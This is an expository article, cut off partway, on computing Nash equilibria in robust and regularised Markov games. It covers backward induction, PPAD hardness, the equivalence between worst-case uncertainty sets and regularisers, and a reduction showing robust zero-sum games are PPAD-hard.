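# When equilibria of robust and regularised Markov games can be computed in polynomial time

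## Markov games, equilibria and what it means to compute one quickly

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several players acting in a shared environment. At each step the players act simultaneously, each receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on their actions. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under chance, and one with a single state and a single step is a matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors. Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in 1953 for two players with directly opposed interests, and researchers now use them in operations research and multi-agent machine learning.

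In a robust Markov game, the players are unsure of the rewards or the transition probabilities, and each plans for the worst model it considers possible. In a regularised Markov game, each player's payoff includes a term that depends on the policy itself, usually a bonus for randomness. The usual solution of either is a Nash equilibrium, a set of independently randomised policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium exists under mild conditions, but a small change in how the uncertainty is modelled can turn an easy computation into one with no known fast algorithm.

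### The game and its equilibria

A finite-horizon Markov game lasts $H$ steps and has $N$ players, a finite set of states $\mathcal S$, and a finite set of actions $\mathcal A_i$ for each player $i$. When the players choose the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ in state $s$ at step $h$, player $i$ receives the reward $r_{i,h}(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities form the transition kernel. A Markov policy $\pi_i$ chooses player $i$'s action from a probability distribution that depends only on the current state and step.

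Once all players have fixed their policies, the value $V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect from state $s$ at step $h$ onward. It obeys a recursion that starts from the end of the game:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_h(s)}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\Big],\qquad V_{i,H+1}^{\pi}=0.$$

For a fixed state and step, the bracket contains one number for each joint action, equal to the immediate reward plus the expected future value. These numbers form an ordinary matrix game called the stage game.

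A set of policies is a Markov-perfect Nash equilibrium if, at every state and every step, no player can raise its value by switching policy while the others keep theirs. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) uses this definition for both robust and regularised games. Because the condition also covers states that play never reaches, it excludes equilibria that depend on a player choosing badly in those states. It is enough to check deviations to Markov policies, because when the opponents use Markov policies, some Markov policy is always a best response, even among policies that depend on the whole history.

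### Backward induction

The stage games at the last step contain only immediate rewards, so one can solve them first. Their values supply the future payoffs needed to solve the stage games one step earlier, and so on back to the first step.

Take a zero-sum game with two steps, in which player 2 pays player 1. At step 2 play is in state $x$ or state $y$, and in each the players choose between two actions. In $x$, player 2 pays 4 if the choices match and nothing if they differ. In $y$, player 2 pays 1 if they match and receives 1 if they differ. Both players should toss a fair coin in either state, which makes $x$ worth 2 to player 1 and $y$ worth 0. The first step has these payments and moves:

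| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | pay 1, go to $x$ | pay 0, go to $y$ |
| Down | pay 0, go to $y$ | pay 1, go to $y$ |

Counting only the immediate payments, the first step is another coin-tossing game, worth 1/2. Backward induction adds the value of the next state to each cell, so the stage game becomes 3 and 0 in the top row, 0 and 1 in the bottom row. If player 1 plays Up with probability $p$, it expects $3p$ against Left and $1-p$ against Right, which are equal at $p=1/4$. The same calculation for player 2 gives Left a probability of 1/4, and the game is worth 3/4. The players reach the cell worth 3 less often than before, because player 2 now has more reason to avoid Left.

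In general the procedure solves $|\mathcal S|\cdot H$ stage games. When the game is not zero-sum, a stage game may have several equilibria with different values. The procedure can use any of them, though the choice changes the stage games at earlier steps. If no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating in any single stage game, no player can gain more than $H\epsilon$ in the game as a whole. The difficulty therefore lies entirely in solving the stage games, except in games without a last step, which need other methods.

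### Linear programmes and what they cannot reach

Let a matrix $A$ hold the payments from player 2 to player 1 in a zero-sum stage game. Player 1 can suppose that player 2 will see through its randomised policy $x$ and answer with the column that costs player 2 least. The largest payment $v$ that player 1 can guarantee is then the solution of

$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k x_k A_{k\ell}\ge v\ \text{ for every column }\ell,\qquad x\ge 0,\quad \sum_k x_k=1.$$

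The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear programme. Algorithms can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. Player 2 minimises its largest expected payment by solving the dual linear programme. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the two optimal values are equal, so the two solutions together form an equilibrium. In the example, the constraints are $3p\ge v$ and $1-p\ge v$, and maximising $v$ again gives $p=1/4$ and $v=3/4$.

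Planning for the worst column is sound only because player 2 gains from player 1's losses. If the players have separate payoff matrices, $R$ and $C$, player 2 may have no reason to play player 1's worst column. In an equilibrium $(x,y)$, the policy $x$ puts weight only on rows that are best against $y$, and $y$ only on columns that are best against $x$. Once we know which rows and columns carry weight, we can find the equilibrium by solving linear equations and inequalities. Trying every combination is impractical beyond small games, since with $n$ actions each there are $(2^n-1)^2$ of them, about a million for ten actions and a trillion for twenty. Lemke and Howson published a cleverer method in 1964, but it has no polynomial-time guarantee, as Becker, Fries and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of the field in *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*.

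### PPAD

Complexity theorists classify the problem of finding an equilibrium using PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions are all guaranteed to exist by the same kind of argument. NP-completeness, the usual way to describe hard problems, fits badly here because it applies to questions whose answer may be no, and Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium.

The reason is easiest to see in End-of-Line, the problem that *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) uses to define the class. Two short programs describe a directed graph whose nodes are the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. One program computes a node's successor and the other its predecessor. No node has more than one arrow in or one arrow out, so the graph consists of lines and loops. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. There must be one, and walking along the line will reach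 it, but the walk may take about $2^n$ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every pair of programs. PPAD consists of the problems that one can translate into End-of-Line in polynomial time.

Two-player games fit the class because the Lemke–Howson method is such a walk. It starts at an artificial point and moves from one pair of candidate policies to the next. In a game without certain ties, the steps form separate paths and cycles, as *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) recounts, and the far end of the starting path is an equilibrium. In an MIT lecture, Constantinos Daskalakis motivates the class with Nash's theorem, Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map of a ball into itself has a fixed point, and Sperner's lemma on coloured triangulations.

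A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Chen, Deng and Teng, showed that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is PPAD-hard and belongs to PPAD. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, call this strong evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm. It is not proof, because nobody has shown that PPAD contains a problem without a polynomial-time algorithm.

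### Exact and approximate equilibria

Some three-player games with integer payoffs have a single equilibrium whose probabilities are all irrational, so a computer cannot write it down as fractions. An entropy bonus has a similar effect even with two players, because it brings exponentials into the policies. The practical target is therefore an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating alone when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

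A crude approximate equilibrium is easy to compute. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou reach $\epsilon=1/2$ in any two-player game by starting from an arbitrary row, finding player 2's best response to it, and then finding player 1's best response to that column. Player 2 plays the column, and player 1 plays each of the two rows with probability 1/2. Neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching, because half the time player 1 is already playing its best response, and half the time player 2 faces the row it responded to. Improvements since then have been slow. Li and Li's algorithm lowered the best polynomial-time guarantee for two players from 1/3 to about 0.3095, which is still nearly a third of the payoff range and too large for most purposes.

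Computing a close approximation to an equilibrium is hard in the same way as computing an exact one. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that in a game with $r$ actions per player, finding an equilibrium with error $1/r$ is PPAD-hard, a theorem that *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) uses as its starting point. A sensible meaning for "quickly" is in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\epsilon$, and an algorithm that fast for all games would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Zero-sum stage games can be solved quickly in this sense, and linear programming even solves them exactly. For a fixed $\epsilon$, all two-player games have an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly $n^{\log n}$. Under a hypothesis about the hardness of End-of-Line, stated in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium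 with Constantly Many Players* (2026), no algorithm is much faster for some small constant errors.

The size of a Markov game is the size of its reward and transition tables, which have entries for every joint action. If each of $N$ players has $A$ actions, the tables hold $N\cdot A^N$ rewards and $|\mathcal S|\cdot A^N$ transition probabilities for each state and step. Two players with ten actions each have 100 joint actions, while ten such players have ten billion. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tables is useful for two players but close to useless for ten, unless the game has structure that allows a shorter description.

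### Why add uncertainty or a regulariser

The numbers in those tables are usually estimates. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, attribute the errors to subjective judgement, scarce data, random measurement error and imprecise implementation. For example, a shop that stocks a new product has to guess how many customers will switch to it from a competitor's. John Harsanyi's classical remedy, from the late 1960s, gives each player a prior probability distribution over the unknown data. But people who can give a plausible range for a number often cannot give a distribution over it. Aghassi and Bertsimas, in *Robust Game Theory* (2006), therefore let each player in a one-shot game maximise its payoff under the worst data in a given set, and proved that an equilibrium exists if the set is bounded. Kardeş and colleagues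 extended the model and the existence proof to games with states.

In 2020, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, applied the idea to learning agents. Their motivating example was autonomous car racing, where policies trained in a simulator may do badly on a real track (the sim-to-real gap). They describe the uncertainty as a fictitious extra player, nature, which picks the worst model for each agent. They also note that a two-player zero-sum game is generally no longer zero-sum once nature is added.

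Regularisation was first used to help with learning. In a plain matrix game, a tiny change in the opponent's policy can switch a player's best response to a different action, and an algorithm that follows best responses may cycle. Subtracting a suitable convex function $\Omega_i(\pi)$ of the policy, such as negative entropy, from player $i$'s payoff makes the best response unique and smooth in the opponent's policy. McMahan and colleagues cite better exploration, stability and convergence as the usual reasons for regularising.

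### Uncertainty sets and robust payoffs

The nominal model is the best guess of the rewards and transitions, and the uncertainty set is the collection of models that the players consider possible. Backward induction can work only if the worst case at one state and step does not restrict the worst case at another. If a bad transition at one step ruled out a bad one later, we could not solve the last step without knowing what had happened before it. Rectangularity is the condition that prevents such links, and it has a stronger and a weaker form.

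An uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and joint action, an idea that goes back to Satia and Lave's 1973 work on single-player problems. It is $s$-rectangular if the worst case can be chosen separately for each state, though the errors for different joint actions in that state may depend on one another. Every $(s,a)$-rectangular set is also $s$-rectangular. Under both definitions, the worst case can also be chosen separately for each step.

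The difference between $(s,a)$-rectangular and $s$-rectangular sets matters for play. Take one state with four joint actions, each with probability 1/4. If each of the four rewards may be too high by up to 1, the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, and the worst case lowers all four, so the player's expected reward falls by 1 whatever the policies. If instead the absolute values of the four errors may sum to at most 1, the set is only $s$-rectangular. The worst case then puts the whole error on one joint action, which is played a quarter of the time, so the expected reward falls by 1/4. It would fall by 1 if the players chose one joint action for certain, so randomising reduces the worst-case loss here but not in the $(s,a)$-rectangular case.

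For a set $\mathcal U_{s,h}$ of possible rewards and transitions at state $s$ and step $h$, player $i$'s robust payoff follows the earlier recursion with a minimum in front:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)=\min_{(r,P)\in\,\mathcal U_{s,h}}\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_h(s)}\Big[r_i(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

A robust Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in these worst-case payoffs. The minimum depends on player $i$ through the rewards and values inside it, so each player has its own worst case, and two players may guard against models that cannot both be true.

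Suppose that in the two-step game Up and Left lead to $x$ with a probability between 0.6 and 1, and otherwise to $y$. Player 1 wants to reach $x$, so its worst case is 0.6, which makes the top-left cell worth $1+0.6\times 2=2.2$ to it. Player 2 pays in $x$, so its worst case is 1, which makes the same cell a loss of 3. Player 1 still plays Up with probability 1/4, because that probability must make player 2 indifferent and player 2's table has not changed. Player 2 now plays Left with probability 5/16 instead of 1/4. The robust payoffs are 11/16 for player 1 and −3/4 for player 2, which add up to −1/16 even though every payment one player receives still comes from the other. Kardeş and colleagues observed the same effect in their model when only the transitions were uncertain. The linear programme for a zero-sum stage game doesn't apply as it stands, because it uses a single table of payments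 and this game has two.

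## How a game with an uncertain model turns into a game with a regulariser

Solving a robust game requires handling the minimum over models inside each player's payoff. Often one can work out this minimum in advance, as the nominal payoff minus a penalty given by a formula in the policies. The result is a regularised game.

### The worst case as a charge

Take a game with one state and one step, in which only the rewards are uncertain. Let $x$ be player $i$'s policy and $y$ the joint policy of the other players. The player's nominal rewards form a table $r^\star$, with a row for each of its own actions and a column for each joint action of the others. The uncertainty set consists of the tables $r^\star+E$, where the error table $E$ can be any member of a closed convex set $\mathcal R$. For one particular $E$, the expected payoff is

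$$x^\top (r^\star+E)\,y \;=\; x^\top r^\star y+\sum_{k,\ell}x_k\,y_\ell\,E_{k\ell}.$$

Only the last sum depends on the error. The products $x_k y_\ell$ are the probabilities of the joint actions, and together they form the table $xy^\top$, the outer product of the two policies. Write $\langle A,B\rangle$ for the sum of the entrywise products of two tables. The worst case is then

$$\min_{E\in\mathcal R}\langle E,xy^\top\rangle=-\max_{E\in\mathcal R}\langle E,-xy^\top\rangle=-\sigma_{\mathcal R}(-xy^\top),\qquad \sigma_{\mathcal R}(Z):=\max_{E\in\mathcal R}\langle E,Z\rangle .$$

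The function $\sigma_{\mathcal R}$ is the support function of $\mathcal R$. So the robust payoff equals the nominal payoff minus a charge:

$$V_i(x,y)=x^\top r^\star y-\sigma_{\mathcal R}(-xy^\top).$$

McMahan and colleagues derive this identity from Fenchel–Rockafellar duality, a general theorem of convex optimisation, but rewriting the minimum as a maximum is enough.

The stage game of the previous section, with payments of 3 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row, illustrates the charge. Without uncertainty, player 1 plays Up and player 2 plays Left with probability 1/4 each, and the game is worth 3/4. Suppose the squares of the four errors may sum to at most $0.4^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst errors are proportional to the probabilities of the joint actions. At these strategies, they lower player 1's rewards by 0.04 for (Up, Left), by 0.12 for (Up, Right)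 and (Down, Left), and by 0.36 for (Down, Right), which is played 9/16 of the time. The expected loss is 1/4, so player 1's robust payoff is 1/2. Player 2's worst errors have the same size but the opposite sign, so its robust payoff is −1.

For a fixed opponent's policy $y$, the penalty is the maximum of a set of linear functions of the player's own policy $x$, one for each error table. It is therefore convex in $x$, as a regulariser should be. Unlike an entropy bonus, it usually also depends on $y$.

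### The two games have the same equilibria

For a matrix game with any number of players, McMahan and colleagues define a regularised game with the nominal rewards and the regulariser

$$\Omega_i(x,y)=\sigma_{\mathcal R_i}(-xy^\top)$$

for each player $i$. Their first equivalence theorem is that a set of policies is a robust Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the regularised one. The proof is short, because every player has the same payoff in both games at every choice of policies. The gains from deviating agree as well, so an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium of one game is an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the other.

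In the example, the old equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium. When player 2 plays Left with probability 1/4, player 1 gets the same nominal payoff whatever it does, so it can reduce its penalty by randomising more evenly. Playing each action with probability 1/2 would gain it about 0.026. In the new equilibrium, player 1 plays Up with probability about 0.30 and player 2 plays Left with probability about 0.21. The penalty pushes each player towards 1/2, so the opponent's policy has to make the nominal payoff push the other way. Player 2 therefore plays Left less often than 1/4, which makes Up less attractive to player 1, and player 1 plays Up more often than 1/4, which makes Left less attractive to player 2.

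The theorem extends to Markov games with known transitions and $s$-rectangular reward uncertainty. At state $s$ and step $h$, the errors that hurt player $i$ most do not restrict the errors elsewhere, so one can apply the identity to each stage game separately:

$$V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_h(s)}\Big[r^\star_{i,h}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P^\star_h(s'\mid s,a)V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}(s')\Big]-\sigma_{\mathcal R_{i,s,h}}\big(-\pi_{i,h}(s)\,\pi_{-i,h}(s)^\top\big).$$

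Backward induction shows that the robust game and the regularised Markov game have the same values and the same Markov-perfect equilibria. The published proof moves the minimum inside the average over joint actions, which only $(s,a)$-rectangular sets allow. Applying the matrix-game identity directly avoids that step, so the theorem holds as stated for $s$-rectangular sets.

The idea comes from problems with a single decision-maker. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that the robust value of a policy under uncertain rewards solves an ordinary planning problem with the regulariser $\sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s)$ subtracted from the reward at each state. Their main interest was speed. On a 5×5 grid with uncertain rewards and transitions, evaluating one policy took 54.8 seconds by solving a minimisation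 problem at every iteration, 0.02 seconds with a regulariser instead, and 0.008 seconds with no robustness at all. Later work has extended the single-agent version. For example, *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same duality to an objective that takes account of reward shaping, which adds hand-designed rewards to guide learning.

With one agent, the regulariser depends only on that agent's policy, and planning remains a sequence of convex problems. In a game, the regulariser also depends on the opponent's policy, through the outer product. The regularised game may then be general-sum even when the nominal game is zero-sum, so the equivalence does not by itself give a fast algorithm.

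### When an equilibrium exists

Earlier existence proofs for robust games assumed a bounded uncertainty set that stays the same whatever the players do. McMahan and colleagues allow the set of reward errors, now $\mathcal R_i(\pi)$, to change with the policies, under three conditions:

1. Some number $L$ bounds the player's expected reward from below, for all policies and all rewards in the corresponding set.
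2. The charge $\sigma_{\mathcal R_i(\pi)}(-\pi_i\pi_{-i}^\top)$ is convex in the player's own policy. It is also continuous at the boundary, where some action has probability zero.
3. When every action has positive probability, the set is bounded and changes continuously with the policies.

A bounded uncertainty set that does not change with the policy satisfies all three conditions. The third condition lets the bound depend on the policy, so it allows errors that grow without limit as a probability approaches zero, as logarithms do.

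The proof follows Nash's approach. The second and third conditions make the robust payoff continuous in all policies, and the second also makes it concave in the player's own policy. A continuous function on the set of policies has a maximum, so every player has a best response. Concavity makes any mixture of two best responses a best response. Continuity ensures that if best responses converge as the opponents' policies converge, their limit is a best response to the limiting policies. These are the hypotheses of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem of 1941, which yields a policy for each player that is a best response to the others' policies.

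For a Markov game, the argument runs backwards through the steps. Once the later policies form an equilibrium, the stage game at the current step again has continuous and concave payoffs, so it has an equilibrium. No player can gain by deviating both now and later, because the later policies are already best responses. This backward argument needs a finite horizon, but equilibria can exist without one. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) proves existence for players who maximise their long-run average reward, provided play can reach every state from every other.

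### Intervals and norm balls

The simplest uncertainty set lets each reward vary on its own. If the entry in row $k$ and column $\ell$ may be too high by up to $d_{k\ell}$, the worst case lowers every entry by its full amount, because no probability is negative. The charge is

$$\sigma_{\mathcal R}(-xy^\top)=\sum_{k,\ell}d_{k\ell}\,x_k\,y_\ell ,$$

and the robust payoff is the ordinary expected payoff from the table $r^\star-d$. The charge is linear in $x$, so randomising does nothing to reduce the risk. If all the $d_{k\ell}$ are equal, the charge is a constant and the equilibria stay where they were. If they differ, the two players of a zero-sum game end up with different pessimistic tables, which is enough to make the game as hard as any two-player game.

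Norm balls link the errors together. The $p$-norm of a vector is $\lVert z\rVert_p=(\sum_k |z_k|^p)^{1/p}$, and the $\infty$-norm is its largest absolute entry. Each $p$ has a partner $p^*$ with $1/p+1/p^*=1$, and Hölder's inequality bounds an inner product by the product of the two norms: $|\langle x,z\rangle|\le\lVert x\rVert_p\lVert z\rVert_{p^*}$. One can measure the size of an error table by how much it can stretch a vector:

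$$\lVert E\rVert_{q\to p^*}=\max_{\lVert v\rVert_q\le 1}\lVert Ev\rVert_{p^*}.$$

Let $\mathcal R$ contain the tables of size at most $\alpha$. Using Hölder's inequality first and the definition of the norm second,

$$-x^\top E y\;\le\;\lVert x\rVert_p\,\lVert Ey\rVert_{p^*}\;\le\;\alpha\,\lVert x\rVert_p\,\lVert y\rVert_q .$$

Some error in the set reaches this bound. Choose a vector $u$ with $\lVert u\rVert_{p^*}=1$ and $\langle u,x\rangle=\lVert x\rVert_p$, and a vector $w$ with $\lVert w\rVert_{q^*}=1$ and $\langle w,y\rangle=\lVert y\rVert_q$. The table $E=-\alpha uw^\top$ has size at most $\alpha$, because $\lVert Ev\rVert_{p^*}=\alpha|\langle w,v\rangle|\le\alpha\lVert v\rVert_q$, and it costs the player exactly $\alpha\lVert x\rVert_p\lVert y\rVert_q$. Hence

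$$\sigma_{\mathcal R}(-xy^\top)=\alpha\,\lVert x\rVert_p\,\lVert y\rVert_q .$$

The theorem in McMahan and colleagues pairs this regulariser with a ball in the $q^*\to p$ norm, but their lemma on dual norms gives $q\to p^*$, as does the derivation here. The two norms are the same when $p=q=2$.

With $p=q=1$, the norm of $E$ is its largest absolute entry and both policies have norm 1, so the penalty is the constant $\alpha$. With $p=q=\infty$, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the probability of the most likely joint action. The penalty is the same when the absolute errors sum to at most $\alpha$, as in the previous section's example where randomising cut the loss from 1 to 1/4. With $q=1$ and any $p$, the uncertainty set limits the $p^*$-norm of each column of errors, and the penalty does not depend on the opponent's policy. For larger $q$, each player's penalty contains a product of the two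 policies' norms, and these products do not cancel in a zero-sum game.

Different uncertainty sets can lead to the same regulariser, because the identity uses the support function only at outer products. The tables whose squared entries sum to at most $\alpha^2$ form a strictly smaller set than the $2\to2$ ball of radius $\alpha$, yet both give $\alpha\lVert x\rVert_2\lVert y\rVert_2$. A player who prepares for the smaller set has therefore also prepared for the larger one, with the same worst-case payoff.

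### Entropy and sets that move with the policy

An entropy bonus adds $\tau H(x)$ to a player's reward, where $H(x)=-\sum_k x_k\log x_k$ and $\tau>0$ sets its strength, so the corresponding regulariser is $\Omega(x)=\tau\sum_k x_k\log x_k$. McMahan and colleagues express this as robustness by giving each joint action an interval of errors that depends on the policy. If the player's own action is $k$, the lower end of the interval is $\tau\log x_k$. They conclude that the equilibria of the regularised game are provably robust.

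These intervals give the entropy term the wrong sign. Only their lower ends matter, so the worst case adds $\tau\sum_k x_k\log x_k=-\tau H(x)$ to the nominal payoff, which penalises randomising. Taken literally, the intervals also violate the convexity condition. In a coin-matching game with such payoffs, a player's best responses are always single actions, and no pair of single actions is stable, so no equilibrium exists. The published proof reverses the sign midway without comment. Derman and colleagues give the correct interval for the single-agent case, $[\log(1/x_k),\infty)$ when $\tau=1$. They also derive intervals for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy $\mu$, $D(x,\mu)=\sum_k x_k\log(x_k/\mu_k)$, and for the negative Tsallis entropy, $\tfrac12(\sum_k x_k^2-1)$.

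Even with the right sign, an uncertainty set that depends on the policy shows little about robustness. For any function $\Omega$, if the errors can be no lower than $-\Omega(x)$, the worst-case payoff is the nominal payoff minus $\Omega(x)$, so any change to the payoffs can be described as robustness to some policy-dependent set. A player considering a deviation also compares its current policy under one set of models with its new policy under another. In the corrected entropy interval, since $\log(1/x_k)$ is never negative, the worst case raises rewards, and the set does not contain the nominal model.

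Every continuous convex regulariser $\Omega$ of the player's own policy is the support function of a set that does not depend on the policy. The set consists of the error vectors $e$, with one entry per action of the player, whose expected cost $-\sum_k x_ke_k$ is at most $\Omega(x)$ for every policy $x$. At each policy that gives every action positive probability, there is a plane that touches $\Omega$ and lies nowhere above it. Since probabilities sum to 1, this plane corresponds to an error vector in the set whose expected cost at that policy is exactly $\Omega(x)$. By continuity, the supremum of the expected cost over the set equals $\Omega(x)$ at the other policies too. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) uses this kind of duality to show that an optimal policy for a regularised single-agent problem is also optimal under a worst-case reward.

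For the divergence $\tau D(x,\mu)$, the formulas for convex conjugates in Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, lead to the fixed set

$$\Big\{e:\ \sum_k\mu_k\exp(-e_k/\tau)\le 1\Big\}.$$

For policy $x$, the worst error in the fixed set is $e_k=\tau\log(\mu_k/x_k)$, the lower end of the moving interval. The fixed set is the union of the moving sets over all policies. In a game, the errors may differ between columns, as long as each column of errors belongs to the fixed set.

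The nominal model ($e=0$) belongs to a fixed set of this kind exactly when the regulariser is never negative. KL divergence is never negative, but negative entropy can be, which explains a disagreement in the literature. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, wrote the entropy objective as a worst case over rewards and warned that the method is not robust with respect to its own training reward. Brekelmans and colleagues used the divergence and reached the opposite conclusion. With $n$ actions and a uniform reference policy, $D(x,\mu)=\log n-H(x)$, so the two objectives differ by the constant $\tau\log n$. This constant shifts the set of rewards but doesn't change any best response.

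An entropy-regularised equilibrium is therefore a robust equilibrium in the ordinary sense, for an unusually shaped set that contains the nominal rewards. With two actions and $\tau=1$, one reward can fall by 0.5 only if the other rises by about 1.05 or more, and neither can fall by as much as $\log 2\approx0.69$. The unweighted average of the rewards over the player's actions never falls below its nominal level. Adding models in which all rewards fall by a further constant would not change any best response. The entropy term itself protects against errors in the relative rewards of the player's actions.

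The table collects the reward sets and their regularisers. In the last three rows the set moves with $x$.

| Errors the player allows for | Regulariser |
|---|---|
| Entry $(k,\ell)$ may be too high by up to $d_{k\ell}$ | $\sum_{k,\ell} d_{k\ell}x_ky_\ell$ |
| Every entry may be wrong by up to $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Absolute errors sum to at most $\alpha$ | $\alpha\max_k x_k\max_\ell y_\ell$ |
| Squared errors sum to at most $\alpha^2$ | $\alpha\lVert x\rVert_2\lVert y\rVert_2$ |
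| $\lVert E\rVert_{q\to p^*}\le\alpha$ | $\alpha\lVert x\rVert_p\lVert y\rVert_q$ |
| Each column $e$ satisfies $\sum_k\mu_k\exp(-e_k/\tau)\le1$ | $\tau D(x,\mu)$ |
| Errors in row $k$ at least $\tau\log(1/x_k)$ | $\tau\sum_k x_k\log x_k$ |
| Errors in row $k$ at least $\tau\log(\mu_k/x_k)$ | $\tau D(x,\mu)$ |
| Errors in row $k$ at least $\tau(1-x_k)/2$ | $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\big(\sum_k x_k^2-1\big)$ |

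### Uncertain transitions

When the transitions are uncertain and the rewards known, the same rewriting applies to the expected future value. Let $\mathcal P_{s,h}$ be the set of possible transition tables at state $s$ and step $h$, with a row for each next state and a column for each joint action. Player $i$'s robust value is

$$V^\pi_{i,h}(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_h(s)}\big[r^\star_{i,h}(s,a)\big]-\sigma_{\mathcal P_{s,h}}\big(-V^\pi_{i,h+1}\,\pi_h(s)^\top\big).$$

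The outer product now combines the joint policy with the player's own future values. McMahan and colleagues call the support function a policy-value regulariser and prove the same equivalence of equilibria for it. The function contains values that depend on later play, so it is not known in advance. Backward induction solves step $h+1$ before step $h$, so these values are available when step $h$ needs them.

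If the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, the support function becomes an average over joint actions. One can then compute the worst expected future value $W_i(s,a)$ for each joint action separately, and the stage game is an ordinary matrix game with entries $r^\star_{i,h}(s,a)+W_i(s,a)$. For two common sets, $W_i$ has a convenient formula. Write $v$ for the player's values at the next step and $P^\star$ for the nominal distribution of the next state. If the KL divergence of the true distribution from $P^\star$ is at most $\beta$,

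$$W_i=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\beta\lambda-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P^\star(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}\Big\},$$

which is a concave problem in one variable. The total-variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If it is at most $\beta$,

$$W_i=\max_{u\ge0}\Big\{\sum_{s'}P^\star(s')\big(v(s')-u(s')\big)-\beta\Big[\max_{s'}\big(v(s')-u(s')\big)-\min_{s'}\big(v(s')-u(s')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

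The published version of the second formula subtracts a maximum from an identical maximum and leaves $u$ out of the first term. The corrected formula describes sorting the next states by value, then moving a probability of $\beta$ from the best ones to the worst. The vector $u$ caps the highest values, and it matters when the best state has probability less than $\beta$.

In the two-step game of the previous section, Up and Left led to state $x$, worth 2 to player 1, with a probability between 0.6 and 1. This range is the total-variation set of radius 0.2 around a nominal probability of 0.8. A KL set of radius 0.105 around the same nominal probability ranges from 0.6 to about 0.957. It would need a radius of at least $\log(1/0.8)\approx0.22$ to include a model in which Up and Left always lead to $x$.

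For sets that are only $s$-rectangular, a norm ball around the nominal transition table penalises the nominal future value by $\beta\lVert v\rVert_p\lVert\pi_h(s)\rVert_q$. Derman and colleagues had found the single-agent version, which regularises both the policy and the values, hence the "twice regularized" of their title. The formula is easy to compute, but the ball contains tables that are not probability distributions, which makes the penalty too pessimistic. If the next state has value 2 or 0, $\lVert v\rVert_2=2$. If it has value 102 or 100, the difference between the two outcomes is the same, but $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is about 143, so the penalty is 71 times larger. In discounted problems without a last step, Derman and colleagues also have to keep the ball small for their method to converge. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 25 states, its radius can be at most about 0.022.

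## Why uncertain payoffs can make a zero-sum game as hard as any two-player game

When the payoffs of a zero-sum game are known only to lie in intervals, each player plans for their own worst case, so the two players' worst-case payoff tables need not sum to zero. McMahan and colleagues proved that, up to a constant, these can be the payoff tables of any two-player game. A polynomial-time algorithm for robust zero-sum games would thus also find a Nash equilibrium of any two-player game. Finding a robust Nash equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard, even with one state, one step and an $(s,a)$-rectangular uncertainty set.

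### The reduction

Take any two-player game, with payoff table $A$ for player 1 and $B$ for player 2. Subtracting a constant from all of a player's payoffs does not change its preferences between policies, so we can assume that no entry of $A$ or $B$ is positive. Now build a zero-sum game in which player 2 pays player 1 the amounts in the table $r^\star$, and let each payment be wrong by up to $\rho$ in either direction, where

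$$r^\star=\frac{A-B}{2},\qquad \rho=-\frac{A+B}{2}.$$

The entries of $\rho$ are never negative, so the intervals make sense. Player 1 receives the payments, and its worst case lowers each of them by the full amount. Player 2 makes the payments, and its worst case raises them. The two worst-case payoff tables are

$$r^\star-\rho=\frac{A-B}{2}+\frac{A+B}{2}=A,\qquad -(r^\star+\rho)=-\frac{A-B}{2}+\frac{A+B}{2}=B.$$

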